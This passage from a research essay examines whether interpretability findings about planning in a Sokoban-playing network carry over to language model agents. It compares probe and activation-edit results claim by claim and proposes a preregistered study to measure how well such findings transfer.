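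It's hard to say how different Claude is from the open models in these studies because, as *Behold Mythos!* notes, Anthropic has not disclosed its size, architecture or training methods. Kimi K3 is easier to compare. It has almost 90 times as many parameters as the larger Qwen2.5 model and uses about three times as many for each token. The tasks are also very different. Luo's agents had at most 24 moves on the grid and 15 steps in the shop, and they wrote little or no reasoning. Developers use Kimi K3 for long programming jobs in which it can write as much as it needs.

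Kimi K3's parameters are public, so researchers with enough computing power could repeat Luo's experiments on it with written reasoning switched on and off. If the gap between the probe and the agent disappeared when the model could reason in writing, the failure would largely result from making agents answer immediately. If the gap remained, it would be much more relevant to the agents that people use.

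## Which findings about game networks carry over to language model agents?

Researchers have used similar probes and edits on game networks and language models, so we can compare the results claim by claim. The table covers six claims that research on game networks might support. None is about prevalence, because nobody has tested a representative sample of either kind of system.

| Claim | Kind | Game networks | Language models | Does it carry over? |
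|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training without a supplied model of the world can produce internal planning | Possibility | The Sokoban network learned to plan routes from reward alone | Some models plan a later word; long internal plans are unproven | Yes, for short plans |
| Probes can read future actions | Representation | Box moves are readable up to about 50 steps ahead | Some rhymes and next moves are readable; longer routes barely | Partly |
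| What probes read drives behaviour | Representation | True of box routes, but not of which box moves next | True in some models and tasks, false in many | Not as a general rule |
| Plans grow from both ends by local extension | Algorithm | Researchers traced this through one network's weights | No evidence | No |
| More computation improves the plan | Algorithm | Extra time makes the plan longer and more accurate | Reasoning settles the next move, but longer routes become harder to read | The benefit does, the explanation doesn't |
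| Probe results need causal checks | Method | Some readable information has almost no effect | The same | Yes |

### Planning without a supplied model of the world

The Sokoban network learned to plan routes without being given a simulator or any plans to copy. Some language models also plan without being given a simulator. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the larger Qwen-3 models sometimes choose a word to suit a later one. These plans are short, and Hanna and Ameisen found that even the largest model they tested rarely planned several tokens ahead.

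For longer tasks, much of the evidence comes from behaviour, which can mislead. Arghal and colleagues put a locked door between GPT-OSS-20B and its goal, so it had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in every attempt, and almost 99 percent of its moves were optimal. Then they removed the door but left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Some of its success with the door may therefore have come from a habit of fetching keys rather than from working out what the key was for.

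The training data for language models also contains many plans, but a model can learn to write in the form of a plan without learning to plan. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes training agents to imagine the future, evaluate it and then act. Agents trained only on examples in this format learned to imitate it without reliably predicting what would happen. Training worked better when it first built the ability to predict, then elicited it, and finally trained the agent with reward.

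### Reading future actions

In Sokoban, a probe's success depends on what it is trained to predict. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the network's action one to ten steps ahead. Each of these probes read a whole layer and had 64 times as many parameters as a probe that read a single square, but they did only slightly better than probes trained on the board itself. The network represents where each move will happen rather than when, so researchers who had tried only these probes might have concluded that it had no plan.

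The weak results from language model agents may have a similar cause. Arghal and colleagues tried to decode GPT-OSS-20B's upcoming moves in order, which resembles the approach that failed in Sokoban. Their decoder was more flexible than a linear probe, so the comparison isn't exact.

Someone could easily try a square-by-square probe on this agent, because the prompt gives each square of the maze its own token. But the activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations for a square near the top of the maze contain no information about a goal further down. Printing the maze twice in the prompt would solve this, because every square in the second copy comes after the entire first copy.

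Outside mazes, how far ahead a probe can read seems to depend on the task. In *Where's the Plan?*, probes worked about eight tokens ahead in couplets but not in ordinary text. So probes can read ahead where a later word constrains earlier ones. For an agent's longer plans, a failed probe is only weak evidence that there is no plan until researchers have tried several ways of describing it.

### From reading to control

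Editing the Sokoban network's representation of a box's route usually changes what the network does, while editing its representation of which box comes next almost never does. Language models also use some of the information they represent and not the rest. Only one of the 14 models in *Where's the Plan?* used the rhyme information at the line break, and the agents in *Represented but Not Used* often chose an action that a probe of their activations ranked below another.

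Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for the source of such mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B had to cross a single 9×9 maze with a key and a locked door, and it could see the whole maze at every step. An agent might choose badly because it is wrong about where it is, because it prefers the wrong outcome, or because it fails to act on what it represents. The researchers used probes to estimate the agent's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. They then inferred from its choices how much it valued each state, and defined the belief–action gap as:

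gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the chosen move)

Both expected values are averages over the possible states, weighted by the probe's probabilities. For example, suppose the probe gives an 80 percent chance that the agent is on a square where moving left is worth 1 and moving right is worth 0, and a 20 percent chance that it is on a square where these values are reversed. Moving left has an expected value of 0.8 and moving right 0.2, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 0.6.

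Over 3,194 decisions, written reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. The probe's accuracy at identifying the agent's exact square fell from 35 to 13 percent, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a more accurate representation of the maze. The 0.467 figure is uncertain, though, because the inferred values predicted only 29 percent of the agent's moves before reasoning, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

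Okcu and colleagues also tested what controls the agent's choice. When they gave it written reasoning from a different decision and forced it to move, its choice followed the transplanted reasoning. The edits they tried on its activations during reasoning had limited effect. For this agent, changing the text seems more effective than editing activations. But swapping a long passage is a much larger change than editing a few activations. The text can also affect the move only through activations, so a better-chosen edit to them might work just as well.

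### Building a plan from both ends

The best-understood finding about the Sokoban network is also the hardest to extend. Comparative process tracing, Steel's method for comparing only the stages where two systems are likely to differ, helps explain why. The table lists the stages Taufeeque and colleagues described and, for each one, what researchers would have to find in a transformer that planned the same way.

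| Stage | In the Sokoban network | Does it depend on a grid or on convolution? | What to look for in a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Boxes and targets activate the squares next to them | Both | Separate partial plans that start from the current situation and from the goal |
| Extending | A kernel copies a planned move to the next square | Both, heavily | A component that turns one planned step into the next, and another that works out what must come before a step |
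| Stopping | Walls and targets contribute negative numbers | On a grid, to mark the place | Features for an impossible step that prevent the plan from including it |
| Pruning | Negative numbers travel back along the route through the extension kernels | Both | Earlier steps that weaken when the later step they served becomes impossible |
| Selecting | Rival directions on a square suppress each other | On a grid, but only to bring the rivals together | Alternative next steps that suppress each other, and that all stay active when researchers cut the connection |

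Extending is the stage most likely to differ. Convolution applies the same small set of weights at every square, which suits Sokoban because pushing a box to the right has the same effect everywhere on an open floor. An agent repairing a database has no such uniform step, since what follows "restore the backup" has little in common with what follows "run the tests".

A transformer could still extend a plan by one step in each layer. The largest models in the three families that *Where's the Plan?* tested have between 62 and 80 layers. But each layer has its own weights, so the model would have to learn much the same rule many times. This may be possible. Bush and colleagues also studied a ResNet with separate weights in each of its 24 blocks, and in a few examples its routes seemed to grow from both ends over successive layers. However, that network, unlike a transformer, used convolution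 on a grid.

A language model reuses the same weights for every token it writes, so if agents build plans by local extension, that process may be easier to find in their written reasoning, where each step can follow from the one before, than within a single pass through the layers.

The transformers researchers have examined so far give little reason to expect the Sokoban algorithm in language model agents. Leela's attention links a later chess move directly to the first one, without passing through the squares between them. The small transformer that finds paths through trees searches only backward from the goal.

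Finding just the last stage in a language model would not be enough to show that the Sokoban account carries over. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active before it wrote its line, which looks a little like two routes competing for a box, but those features came from the sound of a rhyme rather than a chain of planned steps. A better test would measure plan length. Strengthening the extension kernels let the Sokoban network plan longer routes, so strengthening the matching component in a transformer should lengthen its plan, and disabling it should stop the plan from growing.

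The phrase "backward planning" can make the evidence look better than it is, because it has two meanings. In the Sokoban papers, it means building a route from the target towards the box. In Hanna and Ameisen's paper, it means a later word's influence on the words before it. The features for "accountant" promote "an" partly through other features, but nothing in the experiments suggests that the model builds a sequence of planned steps from either end. So neither their positive result with "an" nor their mostly negative result with couplets is evidence about whether language models plan from both ends.

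### More time to compute

Thinking steps help the Sokoban network because its plan keeps developing during those steps. Bush and colleagues found that the network began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training that its plan became readable. But the size of the benefit depends on the network's design. Five thinking steps let a nine-layer network run once per move solve an extra 5.3 percent of medium-difficulty levels, while a one-layer network run nine times per move gained only 0.8 percent.

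In language models, the nearest equivalent is written reasoning. Okcu and colleagues interrupted GPT-OSS-20B at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. The probability of its final move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The model typically settled on a move about halfway through, after changing its preference six times on average. Some of those changes made the choice worse.

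Extra time lengthens the Sokoban network's plan. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, Arghal and colleagues found that extra time mainly settles the next move, while longer sequences of moves become harder to decode. The agent may have kept the rest of its plan in the text, or it may have worked out each move afresh, since it saw the whole maze every time.

A closer test would give a language model more tokens to process, such as a repeated prompt or meaningless filler, without letting it write anything useful. If its internal plan became longer and more accurate, the Sokoban explanation would be more plausible.

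Letting an agent take more actions is different from giving it more computation per action. In the simulated shop from *Represented but Not Used*, the larger Qwen2.5 model scored lower than the smaller one, often because it browsed until it ran out of steps. It still scored lower with the limit doubled to 30 steps.

### Causal checks

The lesson that carries over best is that a probe can find information a network doesn't use. This isn't specific to games, because training rewards a network for its output and doesn't necessarily remove information that the output doesn't need. In the Sokoban network, for example, Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes had relied partly on channels that were only correlated with the plan, which helps explain why edits based on those probes worked less well than edits to the path channels.

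Edits to a plan may work poorly in the part of a network where the plan is easiest to read. In the nine-layer Sokoban network, a probe read box routes slightly better in layer 8 than in layer 6, but edits worked far better in layer 6. *Represented but Not Used* reports a similar mismatch in language model agents.

Causal checks need controls. *Where's the Plan?* replaced an activation at the rhyme word with zeros, and then with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither change redirected the rhyme, so the successful patches didn't work just by disturbing the model. A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the network may keep a second copy of the information or the edit may be too weak. Bush and colleagues had to make their edits four times stronger in the nine-layer network and the ResNet.

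### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows where people who disagree about extrapolation usually part ways. Let c be the probability that source and target share the cause of a feature, and let b be the rate at which the feature otherwise occurs in the target. If researchers find the feature in the source, the probability that the target has it too is:

c + (1 − c)b

If b is 0.3 and c is 0.2, the probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. If c is 0.8 instead, it is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. Two people who agree about everything the Sokoban experiment found can therefore differ this much if they disagree about c.

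These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that a shared cause always produces the feature, but the formula helps explain why c is the disputed quantity. Researchers can estimate b by testing language models. For example, one of 14 models used the rhyme at the line break, which suggests a rate of about 0.07. Even this estimate is rough, because the 14 models came from only three families, and Trott points out that the models available to researchers are not a representative sample of possible models.

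To estimate c, researchers need to know why the source has the feature. The Sokoban network might represent routes because it was trained by reward, because bad pushes are irreversible, because its state is laid out like a board, or because of some combination. A language model agent shares only some of these properties, so the estimate depends on which ones led the Sokoban network to represent routes.

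The value of c also differs between claims about the same network. It is high for the claim that probes need causal checks, since any trained network may carry information it doesn't use. It is low for local extension, which relies on convolution. Trott suggests that a mechanism is more likely to appear across language models if its function is closely tied to tokens and to the training objective. Attending to the previous token is closely tied to both, but extending a plan one square to the right isn't.

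### A study that would measure transfer

Researchers could estimate c instead of arguing about it. They would need to make predictions from the Sokoban network and count how many hold in other systems:

1. **Fix the predictions.** Before examining a new system, the researchers publish what they expect to find, how they will look for it and what would count as failure. One prediction might be that a probe can read a box's direction from a single square, and another that editing this information changes the next move at least twice as often as a random edit of the same size.
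2. **Add control features.** They also list features that they looked for in the Sokoban network and didn't find, such as "the action to take in three steps". How often these appear in the new systems gives an estimate of b.
3. **Change one thing at a time.** They replace the Sokoban network with a transformer trained by reward on the same levels. Next they give the transformer the board as text, then train it to predict written solutions instead of pursuing reward. After that they use a pretrained language model, then let it reason in writing, and finally move to a different task with irreversible actions.
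4. **Repeat and report everything.** They train several copies of each small system from different random starts, and publish every failed prediction. Selective publication made many animal results look stronger than they were, and it could easily do the same here.

If p is the share of the Sokoban predictions that hold, rearranging the formula gives c = (p − b)/(1 − b). If 60 percent of the predictions hold and 30 percent of the control features appear, c is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Calculating c at each stage would also show where the predictions start to fail. For example, a sharp drop after the change to text would suggest that the earlier success depended partly on the board-shaped state.

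Bush and colleagues have done part of such a study. They kept the training method largely the same and tested Sokoban networks of two other sizes, a ResNet, and a network of the original design on a simplified Pac-Man. The original concepts appeared in all the Sokoban networks, and editing those concepts changed behaviour, though the layers where edits worked best differed between networks.

In Pac-Man, the researchers used probes and found little evidence that the network represented the direction from which the player would next enter each square. After some experimentation, they found that probes could decode this direction when it was limited to the next 16 moves. They reported the change and called the results very preliminary. In a transfer study, this would count as one failed prediction and one new hypothesis to test on another network.

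Two features of Pac-Man could explain the failure. The player has to visit almost every square to eat the food, so a network gains little from representing whether the player will ever enter a given square. The ghosts also make distant moves hard to predict. An agent working with web pages and error messages faces similar uncertainty, so its internal plans may be shorter than the Sokoban network's even if it stores them in the same way.

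Other studies cover different parts of the design, but none started with fixed predictions from a game network and then tested them in a language model. Trott compared 36 language models that differed only in size and random start. Jacopin tried to reproduce a result from Claude in smaller open models and reported that the attempt mostly failed. Arghal's and Okcu's teams studied a language model in mazes, a useful intermediate task between Sokoban and ordinary agent work.

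### Why not study the agent directly?

The most serious objection to using game networks as evidence about language models is that studying language models directly makes them unnecessary. For most of the six claims, the verdict depended on evidence from language models. If researchers can probe and edit Kimi K3 itself, a result from a Sokoban network seems to add little, and the transfer study would put a lot of effort into measuring the reliability of evidence nobody needs.

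Trott considers a version of this objection, in which automated tools find mechanisms so quickly that researchers can simply examine each new model. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of how models resemble one another, to measure progress and make sense of so many separate results. This is a good defence of studying generalization, but it doesn't justify studying game networks in particular, because comparisons between language models could support the same theory.

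A stronger reply is that direct study depends on methods, and researchers need a place to learn when those methods fail. If a probe fails to find a plan in Kimi K3, researchers can't tell whether the model has no plan or the probe looked for the wrong thing. They know that the Sokoban network has a plan, so they could discover that probes for "the action in three steps" miss it. That result should make them more cautious about negative findings in agents, whatever the value of c for the plan itself.

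The objection still holds for much extrapolation. When researchers can run a convincing intervention on the target system, the result should outweigh anything they inferred from Sokoban. Small language models trained to carry out a known plan might also be better than game networks for testing methods, since they are more like the target. However, the training method could affect how easy the plan is to find.

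Researchers still have to base predictions about closed or future models on some other system, but an open language model that already works as an agent would usually be a better choice than a network that plays Sokoban.
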